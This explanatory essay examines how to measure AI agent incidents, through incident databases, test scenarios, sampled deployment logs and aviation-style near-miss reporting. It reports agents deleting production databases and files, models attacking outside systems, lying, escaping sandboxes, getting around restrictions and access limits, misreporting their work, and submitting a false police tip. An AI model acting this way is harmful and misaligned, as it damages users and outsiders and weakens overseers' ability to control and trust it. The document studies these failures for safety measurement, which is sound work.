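The human editors of the AI Incident Database accept alleged harms and near harms "where an AI system is implicated". In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to apply a but-for test before admitting an incident, asking whether it would have happened without the AI system. The database therefore can't show how often AI, as opposed to a person or a setting, was a but-for cause. Whether an incident is included can also depend on which explanation an editor accepts. An editor who accepted Amazon's argument that any developer tool could have caused the Kiro outage might leave it out.

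The editors prefer primary documents such as court filings and company disclosures, then independent reporting. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. They normally leave out errors that never leave testing or a private draft, and dangers that a built-in safeguard stopped as designed. They may also group repeat incidents with the same system, causes and harms as "variants" of the first. A fault that affects a hundred users can therefore count as one incident, which understates how often recurring causes occur.

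The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that uses only news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service gathers over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the AI-related events that involve actual harm (incidents) or possible harm (hazards). Another model writes the summary and details of each event from three articles, preferably from highly ranked outlets.

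This design tends to preserve the first explanation. The software writes the summary when it adds an event, and it attaches new articles for only four days. The OECD warns that the system is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. Anthropic withdrew its claim about its models' beliefs six weeks after publishing it. An entry based on the July coverage would therefore keep the old explanation, and the correction might appear as a second event.

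The third database, the AIAAIC repository, includes two of the filters in its definition. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as covering "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or could cause harm. This excludes data corruption that is gradual or stays hidden. Members of the public can submit cases to AIAAIC and to the AI Incident Database, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that both consist mainly of news and trade media reports.

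No published study appears to have measured what share of agent incidents reaches any of the three. The editors, Atherton and McGregor, expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be over-represented, and harms inside private organisations to be under-represented. They warn against treating incident counts as safety rates.

Two analyses of the OECD's data show how closely its counts follow the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation, found that the number of reported incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable. The rise could therefore come from more news about AI, without agents or other systems becoming more dangerous. The stable share doesn't measure safety either, because it divides incidents by news events rather than by uses of AI. *Trends in AI incidents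 and hazards reported by the media* sorted the coverage into 14 themes, such as privacy and cyberattacks, and found that some themes' share was falling as others' grew, which can happen because journalists lose interest in a theme.

The record can also be tested against expert opinion. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a large collection of incidents to re-rank 20 kinds of risk that security experts had already ranked. Three could not be measured from the incidents. For the other 17, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.20, where 0 is chance, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model, ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incidents. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts and second in the incidents.

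Reports would show this pattern if more visible incidents were more likely to be reported. Anyone can spot a chatbot's false statement, but the victim of a prompt injection may never learn of it. The experts could also be wrong, or they could be thinking of damage, whereas incident counts measure frequency. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Agreement on causes

Once an incident is in a database, someone has to assign it a cause, often from a few news articles. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that only 188 of more than 750 incidents had labels from the database's main scheme for causes of failure. The scheme lets labellers mark each cause as known or potential, but that distinction is easy to lose when someone adds up the labels. Some causes would rarely appear in public reports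 at all. Ezell and colleagues give the example of poor instructions to the people who rated a model's answers during training.

Agreement between labellers varies with the material:

- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children. Two people independently labelled 150 of them, and their agreement on how the system had failed fell below the usual standard of 0.80. The study therefore treats every finding based on those labels as provisional.
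- *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 production incidents in services that run AI models. Engineers sorted them into four broad types of root cause, and a second labelling of 31 incidents agreed about 90% of the time, a score of 0.89.

Engineers may have had better evidence about production faults than outsiders have about public incidents. They also had only four categories to choose from and a rulebook that two raters had already tested and revised, so internal records alone may not explain the gap.

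Labellers can agree on a cause and still be wrong. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two labellers agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample. But for two cases of invented legal advice or citations, both chose the category for legal liability, which was the consequence, rather than the mechanism, a model's hallucination. People who read the same article can also agree because they both accepted the journalist's explanation. Automated labelling has the same problem. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to list possible causes, but the model works from the reports in the AI Incident Database.

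### Two users' accounts

Grigorev's lost database shows how much the stated cause can vary between sources. He was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and lists the ones it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev explains that he put a new website into the same Terraform setup as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

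Grigorev had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began building duplicates. He stopped it, told Claude to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied over an archive containing the old state file. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which included the course platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one by one, and Grigorev let it run. The command removed the platform, its database and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

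Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault", and blamed his over-reliance on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. But his short post on X, quoted by deepakness in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, began, "Claude Code wiped our production database with a Terraform command." Tom's Hardware and Fortune blamed the agent in their headlines, but the Tom's Hardware article went on to mention "improper supervision", and Nolan, in Fortune, called a setup mistake the root cause.

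Incident databases can describe the same incident differently. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Code Agent Reportedly Deleted DataTalks.Club Production Infrastructure, Database, and Snapshots* mentions an outdated state file and a destroy command. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a model-written summary, cites "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". A labeller could find support in these entries for recording an agent failure, a misconfiguration or a user error.

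The missing state file was a but-for cause of the loss, since there would otherwise have been no duplicates to clean up. But restoring the file exposed the platform to deletion. If Claude had left the current list in place, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates. Grigorev didn't notice that Claude had replaced the list. The headlines hide his part in the loss, but his readiness to take the blame can also hide the agent's part.

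Gupta's account focuses on the agent. Gemini failed to create a folder but carried on as if it had succeeded, and tried to move his files into it. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. According to the news report in the AI Incident Database, each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last. Gemini's confession was partly wrong, because it said the files had gone to "an unknown location". The agent could have avoided the loss by checking that the folder existed.

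Gupta also published what the database's editors call a purported record of the full session. Lemkin never published one for the Replit incident. If Gupta's record survives, others can use it to check the order of the commands, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes his post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as deleted.

In the post discussed on Hacker News, Gupta said he was ready to pay for Claude because he wanted an AI "that doesn't accidentally delete my files". Seven months later, Claude Code ran the command that erased Grigorev's platform. Two incidents aren't enough to tell which agent is safer. Neither is a clear case of an agent defying an order, although both could easily be reported as an agent gone wrong.

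### Correcting for the missing incidents

Statisticians have three main ways of dealing with a record like this, and each needs information that the record doesn't contain.

An analyst can correct for uneven publication by dividing the number of published incidents from each cause by that cause's publication rate. If one misconfiguration in 100 becomes public, each published one represents 100. In the invented example, this gives 20/0.10 = 200 cases of disobedience, 6/0.01 = 600 misconfigurations and 1/0.005 = 200 silent errors, which matches the true mix. The analyst must know the publication rates, or at least their ratios, and no rate can be zero. If the analyst puts the rate for misconfigurations at 2% instead of 1%, the estimate for them halves to 300 and the share of disobedience rises from 20% to 29%. Causes with the lowest publication rates also get the largest weights, so one more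 published silent error would add 200 incidents to the estimate.

A company with a complete internal list of incidents could work out its own reporting rates by checking which ones became public. Those rates might not apply to other companies, since a well-known company attracts more coverage than an obscure one.

The overlap between two databases can be used to estimate the total number of public incidents. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. For databases, the estimate is the number of incidents in the first times the number in the second, divided by the number in both. For example, if there are 27 public incidents and one database holds 18 of them, another holds 15, and 10 are in both, the estimate is 18 × 15 / 10 = 27, which matches the true total.

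That estimate matches the number of public incidents, but there were 1,000 incidents in total. The method assumes that every incident has a chance of appearing on each list, and that being on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. An incident that nobody published can't enter a database built from news, and databases that follow the same big stories will share more incidents than independent ones would. With 13 shared incidents instead of 10, the estimate falls to about 21, which is below the number of public incidents.

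A list that doesn't depend on publicity would work better. Grigorev opened a support ticket with Amazon before he wrote his post, and a cloud provider could search such tickets for deletions by agents. But if the tickets covered 100 of the 1,000 incidents, only about three of those would also be public. The estimated total would be 900 with an overlap of three, 1,350 with two and 675 with four. Severe losses probably lead to both tickets and posts, which would make the estimate too low.

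**Sensitivity bounds.** An analyst who doesn't know the publication rates can still ask how far they would have to differ to overturn a conclusion. Let *a* be how many times likelier disobedience is to become public than misconfiguration, and *b* how many times likelier it is than a silent error. The true share of disobedience is then estimated as:

20 / (20 + 6*a* + *b*)

If both ratios could lie anywhere between 1 and 20, the share lies between 12.5% and 74%. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting 74% alone, and the range still rules out some claims. Misconfiguration is the more common cause if *a* exceeds 20/6, or about 3.3. Anyone who thinks a disobedient agent is at least four times as likely to make the news as a misconfigured one should therefore conclude that misconfiguration is more common, even though the record contains 20 cases of disobedience and 6 of misconfiguration.

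The bounds are valid only if the true ratios lie within the chosen range, and justifying that range requires evidence from outside the record. The bounds also don't account for sampling error or mislabeled cases. If two of the 20 cases labeled as disobedience were misconfigurations reported under misleading headlines, the tipping point would fall from 3.3 to 2.25.

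## Failure rates from tests and from sampled deployment logs

Correcting the public record requires evidence that doesn't depend on publicity. Developers can get it either by testing an agent, which means putting it in a chosen situation many times and counting the failures, or by sampling the logs of real use. Both methods produce failure rates, but a test gives the rate only for the situation the testers built.

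The number of incidents also depends on how often that situation arises. Let n be the number of runs in a given situation and r the share of those runs in which the agent does harm. Then:

expected incidents = Σ (n × r), summed over all situations

Suppose a company's coding agent completes a million runs a year, and only three situations ever lead to harm.

| Situation | Runs a year (n) | Failure rate in tests (r) | Expected incidents |
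|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible task with a way out of the sandbox | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| A task that needs a permission the agent lacks | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| A cleanup with a credential for the live database | 50,000 | 0.3% | 150 |

The impossible tasks have the worst test score but account for the fewest incidents, 8 out of 198. A perfect fix for them would prevent those 8, whereas replacing nine in ten of the live credentials with ones for a test copy would prevent 135 without any change to the model. These totals count every incident equally, so the 8 may still deserve attention first if they are attacks on strangers and the 150 incidents involving live credentials are deletions that a backup can reverse.

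### The rebuilt security exercise

After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic built new tests in which a model starts the task from the beginning, unlike in its reruns of the original transcripts. In one test, the model had to solve a security exercise on a simulated internet, and the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as publishing backdoored software, hacking an outside system, lying to someone or inventing a false identity. Across 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Chance can't plausibly explain Mythos 5's higher rate, but it could easily explain the two-point difference between the newer models.

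Anthropic gives several reasons not to read these as real-world rates. Another AI model, the auditor, ran the scenario and tried to elicit misbehavior, which probably produced more harm than a fixed environment would have. Anthropic also doesn't know how often an impossible task or an ambiguous authorization arises in real use, so n is unknown.

The third problem is that the models were right to think they were in a simulation. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. A model wrote the supposedly human messages, so if they read like model output, the models being tested were justified in concluding that the environment was simulated. The test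 therefore can't clearly distinguish a model that would attack a real company from one that recognized the scenario as a simulation.

The rates also vary greatly between scenarios. Anthropic built a second set of coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing its sandbox or breaking out of it. It also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
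|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. The security exercise alone would have placed Sonnet 4.6 among the safer models.

Mythos 5's earlier tests had the same limitation. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behavior roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's in the model's system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a release. But in the rebuilt exercise, Opus 4.8 did severe harm in 39% of runs, less than half of Mythos 5's rate. Although the earlier rating may have been fair for the situations it covered, Anthropic had never run a test with a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of a real system and could not be solved within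 its scope.

Only six of the 141,006 real test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026 were harmful, or about one in 23,500. This is compatible with an 82% failure rate in the rebuilt scenario, because the real runs involved various models and many probably had a solvable task or no working route to the internet. Across the roughly 481 million transcripts of the wider scan, the rate falls to one in 69 million. Almost all of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, however, so this lower rate is little evidence of how the models behave when they have it.

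### Test scores and monitoring for Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, contains both kinds of evidence. Anthropic tested the model for destructive actions in two ways and monitored its employees' use of it.

| Evidence | What Anthropic counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated production work | Destructive actions | Test runs | 0.3% |
| Reruns of real coding sessions | Destructive next actions | Single actions sampled just before a known failure | 18% to 25% |
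| Monitoring of internal use | Attempts to get around restrictions | All monitored completions | Under 0.01% |

In the simulated production work, the model took over a half-finished task under time pressure, with no person to ask. The task was hard to solve without side effects. The model took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up before looking for a safe alternative. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary that includes values from the card's charts, reports that these two kinds of failure together came to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5.

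For the reruns, Anthropic found internal coding sessions in which a model had deleted files, killed jobs or forced changes to a code repository without permission. It cut off each session just before the destructive action and sampled one new action. The rates in the table also come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which gives 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

The tests measure what the model does in situations that tend to prompt the behavior. Monitoring measures how often the monitor catches that behavior in ordinary work, most of which presents no such situation. If a model failed in 20% of these situations, and one completion in 2,000 involved such a situation, the overall failure rate would be 0.01%.

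The figures also count different things, since an agent can get around a restriction without destroying anything, and vice versa. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long run can contain hundreds, so a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 2% of runs with 200 completions contain an attempt. The monitoring also covered both the final version of Mythos Preview and earlier versions, which behaved worse.

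A company deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised on a live database should look at the test results, because its situation resembles the test scenarios. To predict the number of incidents across all its work, the company would start from the monitoring data. A rate of 0.01% still means 1,000 cases in 10 million completions. Mythos 5.1 shows the same contrast. Its system card reports that unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, although the model did severe harm in a third of the rebuilt exercises.

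Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs for all users despite specific warnings to be careful. Incidents had become more frequent even though the model was less prone to reckless tool use than its predecessors. Anthropic attributed this mostly to wider use and compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice because people hire experts for harder climbs. For example, if the failure rate halves while the number of risky tasks triples, incidents rise by half, and an investigator who saw only the count might wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

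Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before allowing employees to use it as an agent, but the most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored use. The AI auditor had trouble simulating very long sessions, a day of testing produced too few transcripts to reveal rare behavior, and the small group of testers did not try everything that employees later did.

### Causes that are hard to script

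The monitoring also showed that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. Changing the access or fixing the bug might have prevented many of these attempts. A table of test scores would not show this, because testers usually give every model the same tools, permissions and instructions. Any difference in the scores then looks like a difference between models, and a dangerous permission shared by all the runs may raise every score without anyone seeing its effect.

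Testers could measure that effect by keeping the model fixed and varying the permissions. But they seldom have a reason to script the particular mistakes people make. Alexey Grigorev lost his course platform partly because he had left a state file on his old laptop. The Replit deletion reached live data because development and production shared a database, whereas a test normally runs on disposable data. A scenario that could lead a model to delete a table is much easier to write, and a grader can check whether the table is still there more easily than whether a team had agreed who was responsible for the backups.

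An open internet connection made Anthropic's four security incidents possible. Testing Claude a million times would show what it does once connected, but not how often Anthropic and its contractors leave a connection open. To learn that, they would have to audit the environments.

Tests with a simulated user, or no user, also miss changes in how people supervise agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A model that runs bad commands at a constant rate could therefore cause more or less damage as its users gain experience, depending on whether they interrupt it in time.

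### Sampling real use

A random sample of real runs is the best source of a denominator for failure rates, because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. If half of all runs use a broad credential, an investigator can see that in the sample, then compare how often harm occurs in runs with a broad credential and in runs without one. Neither a news database nor a test built around a broad credential can provide the share of real runs that use one.

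The largest public example comes from the same study of autonomy, in which Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is an estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions, not how often they fail, because most of those roughly 8,000 calls may have done exactly what the user wanted.

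Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose 100 coding runs make 200 reversible calls each, and 100 shopping runs make two calls each, one of which is an irreversible payment. Irreversible actions are then 0.5% of calls but occur in 50% of runs. Anthropic acknowledged this bias but could not correct it because it could not reliably group its customers' API calls into runs.

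The sample also covers only one company's customers, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figures may not apply to agents in hospitals or banks, or to agents built on other models. Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic could not tell whether financial trades went through, and it suspected that many apparent thefts of data were tests.

Classifier errors matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose 100 runs in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 80 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. It will flag about 1,080 runs, of which 1,000 are false alarms, so the flagged rate is more than ten times the true rate. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged runs. The 20 missed cases are much harder to find because they make up about one in 50,000 of the unflagged runs. A check of 1,000 unflagged runs would find none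 98% of the time.

Most of the missed incidents may also have the same cause. If a survey relies on a monitor that treats what the model writes as true, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5, it would specifically undercount incidents caused by persuasive but biased reasoning.

Other harms don't appear in the transcript. In the seven-step log, the agent reported that it had removed five old tables from the test copy, and a classifier reading that transcript might well label the run a success. To estimate how often such harms occur, a company would have to check a random sample of runs against the records of the databases and other systems the agents changed.

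### Predicting rates from real conversations

Developers can also use sampled conversations to estimate failure rates before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Because the conversations are a random sample, each situation appears roughly as often as it does in real use, so the estimated failure rate reflects both how common each situation is and how often the model fails in it.

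They compared the predictions with what happened after release, across models in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehavior for which both methods made predictions. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The same grader scored the predictions and the real conversations, so agreement between them doesn't show that the grader was right.

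The method is less reliable when tools are involved. Its worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model calls a search tool just to do arithmetic. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to changes in what people asked. Their main samples also left out traffic from business customers, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they cover little of the work in which an agent could delete a company's database.

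Outsiders can try the same approach with public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and predicted three recent models' real rates of misbehavior to within about a factor of three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. Sample size is also a limit, since by the rule of three, 100,000 conversations will probably miss a behavior whose true rate is far below 0.003%.

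### METR's 44 incidents

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to The Decoder, the report draws on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where these incidents came from.

| Source | Incidents | How they entered the list |
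|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases of cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

The number of runs behind each of these sources is unknown, and each source selected its incidents differently. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests. If it had included them all, the share of the list that came from its tests would have risen from 41% to at least 79%, with no change in the agents' behavior. Of the 44 incidents on the list, 25 (57%) involved some deception as well as overreach. The share of all agent misbehavior that is deceptive could be different, because deception may have helped make a case interesting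 enough to include.

The list is no safer for comparing companies. Anthropic's system cards supplied almost half of the incidents, and 13 came from the card for Mythos Preview alone, a model Anthropic considered its best-aligned at release. A developer that described its incidents in a single vague paragraph might have contributed none. The entry rule also affects the mix of causes because it requires deliberate defiance. The list would leave out an agent that deleted the wrong database because of a mistake or a bad setting.

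METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. None of the 44 incidents involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

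## Near-miss reporting and what it can correct

Neither METR's list nor a news database would normally include an honest mistake that did no damage. American aviation has collected voluntary reports of such mistakes from the people involved for 50 years. A similar system for agents would reveal causes that the public record misses, but voluntary reports wouldn't show how common each cause is.

### The aviation system

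On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

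The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then set up a reporting program. It asked NASA, the US space agency, to run it, because it recognized that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA helps to pay for it, and NASA, which can't punish anyone, handles the reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

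1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else with something to report files a form online or by post.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen it within five working days and decide how much further work it needs.
3. If it describes a hazard, they send an alert, without identifying the reporter, to an organization that can fix the problem.
4. They combine reports of the same event, and may phone a reporter to clarify details.
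5. NASA returns the slip bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing, removes all identifying data and destroys the original report.
6. The reports chosen for full analysis enter a public database under standard codes.

The proof of filing can protect the reporter from penalties. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within 10 days and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence.

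NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. A 2023 alert concerned a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting, at a radio beacon called Gipper. The FAA confirmed that a published chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop, and promised to correct them. A pilot and a controller who each followed their own chart correctly could have disagreed about where the aircraft would turn. NASA has no authority to correct hazards itself, so it could only pass on the warning.

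### What voluntary reports can't count

NASA cautions that the voluntary reports in the database are not a random sample of events, and that the existence of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. Several thousand reports of aircraft at the wrong altitude might cover more than half of such events or only a small fraction, so the number of reports is at best a minimum for the number of events.

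Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. Monthly reports to a smaller program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the fall may reflect seasonal effects, safer flying or fewer people reporting.

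The mix of reported causes depends on who reports. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of the February 2026 reports and mechanics 3%, so a fault that only a mechanic would notice is less likely to be reported. NASA also describes its public database as holding the "most engaging, pertinent reports", so counts of causes there would be skewed towards interesting cases, though less than counts from news stories.

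Researchers can measure under-reporting in hospitals because patients' records exist whether or not anyone files a report. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues compared methods of finding harm in 795 patient records from three US hospitals. They identified 393 harmful events. Voluntary reports had caught 4 of these, while reviewers who searched the records for clues, such as a doctor ordering an antidote, found 354. A year later, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of harmful events to their hospitals' incident systems. In most of those cases, staff hadn't thought the event was reportable. Near misses are probably reported even less often, since there is no injury that staff have to explain.

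### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

Near-miss reports can help prevent accidents only if near misses and accidents have causes in common. The same cause led one flight to narrowly miss a mountain and TWA 514 to later crash into it, but one pair of flights isn't enough evidence that near misses and accidents generally share causes.

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers learned this ratio. Heinrich's records have not survived, so nobody can check the figures. Even if they were right, they wouldn't show that the 300 harmless accidents had the same causes as the serious one, because they only describe how often outcomes of different severity occur.

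In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf used reports from British railways to test whether near misses and accidents have the same causes. They compared near misses with events that caused damage and events that caused injury or death. Only 3 of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions across the three groups. This supports the shared-cause claim for railways, although moderate differences could easily go undetected in a limited set of reports.

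Other evidence, however, suggests that deaths and minor injuries differ in their mix of causes. In US private industry, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.4 in 2023, while the rate of fatal injuries among all US workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. If the mix of causes were the same, the two rates should have fallen together. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe. But US investigators found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same part of the plant, which were a much more useful warning than slips and cuts.

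The assumption therefore works best for near misses of the same kind as the accident. Even then, the proportions can differ, because whether an event is recorded as a near miss or an accident depends on whether a safeguard stopped it. Suppose that vague requests lead agents to attempt 100 harmful deletions, and a permission check stops 99. In another 10 cases, an agent finds and uses a stronger credential, and the check stops only 2.

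| Cause | Near misses | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 99 | 1 |
| Agent uses a stronger credential | 2 | 8 |

Both causes appear in both columns, but vague requests account for 98% of the near misses and 11% of the incidents. A company that fixed only the most common cause of its near misses would prevent one incident in nine. Near misses can reveal a cause before it does harm, but they aren't enough to estimate how much harm it does.

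### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is a rare company report about events with little effect. Anthropic grouped them into four kinds of behavior: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the four security incidents. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, each of which Anthropic notified.

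Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

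The spam filter made this a near miss, but it didn't alert anyone that an AI agent had submitted the tip. Anthropic's published account of its large September log search wouldn't have revealed the tip either, because it mentions only cases at least as severe as the known incidents.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This behavior resembles the security incidents in which a model attacked outsiders after its task had become impossible. The similarity is some evidence that minor and serious events share a cause, but Anthropic chose the label, and it describes what the model did more than why. Ordinary web tasks also wouldn't normally involve several of the conditions behind the serious incidents, such as instructions to hack a target.

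The false tip fits the label less well. If the instructions only asked the model to carry out tasks on live pages, submitting a form was close to following them, and the tip would not have been sent without the decision to use real websites. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring. Whichever explanation is right, this should prevent repeats in those evaluations, but not when customers use the models.

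Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't work out how often each of the four kinds of behavior occurs or check the proposed causes. They can still add these behaviors to a list of things to test for.

### What an agent near-miss report would need

Ezell and colleagues say that investigators can also use their framework for hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Such a report needs much of the same evidence as an incident report, along with an account of what prevented the harm. Suppose that in the seven-step log, the database account could read the live tables but not delete them. The agent's command at step 6 would then have failed. A useful report might contain these entries:

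| Part of the report | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or reversed action | A command to drop five tables in `shop`, refused before it ran | What harm was close |
| Safeguard | The account's permissions; the scaffold's approval rule was off | How many protections remained |
| Agent's next step | It looked for another credential | Whether it accepted the refusal |
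| Log | Exact prompts, tool results, versions and a snapshot | Which factors to change in reruns |
| Number of runs | 12 refused drops in 4,000 clean-up runs that month | How often agents reach the safeguard |

If someone reversed the action afterwards, the report should also include how long the data were missing and whether recovery depended on luck. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a near miss and an incident as an open problem. Recovered data can be hard to classify because a table that was missing for two days, rather than ten seconds, may have stopped a business from working.

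A near miss is often easier to study than an incident because the environment is still intact. If a request to delete a database is refused, for example, the company can copy the database immediately and use the copy for reruns. After a real deletion, it may have no copy of the database as it was just before the deletion.

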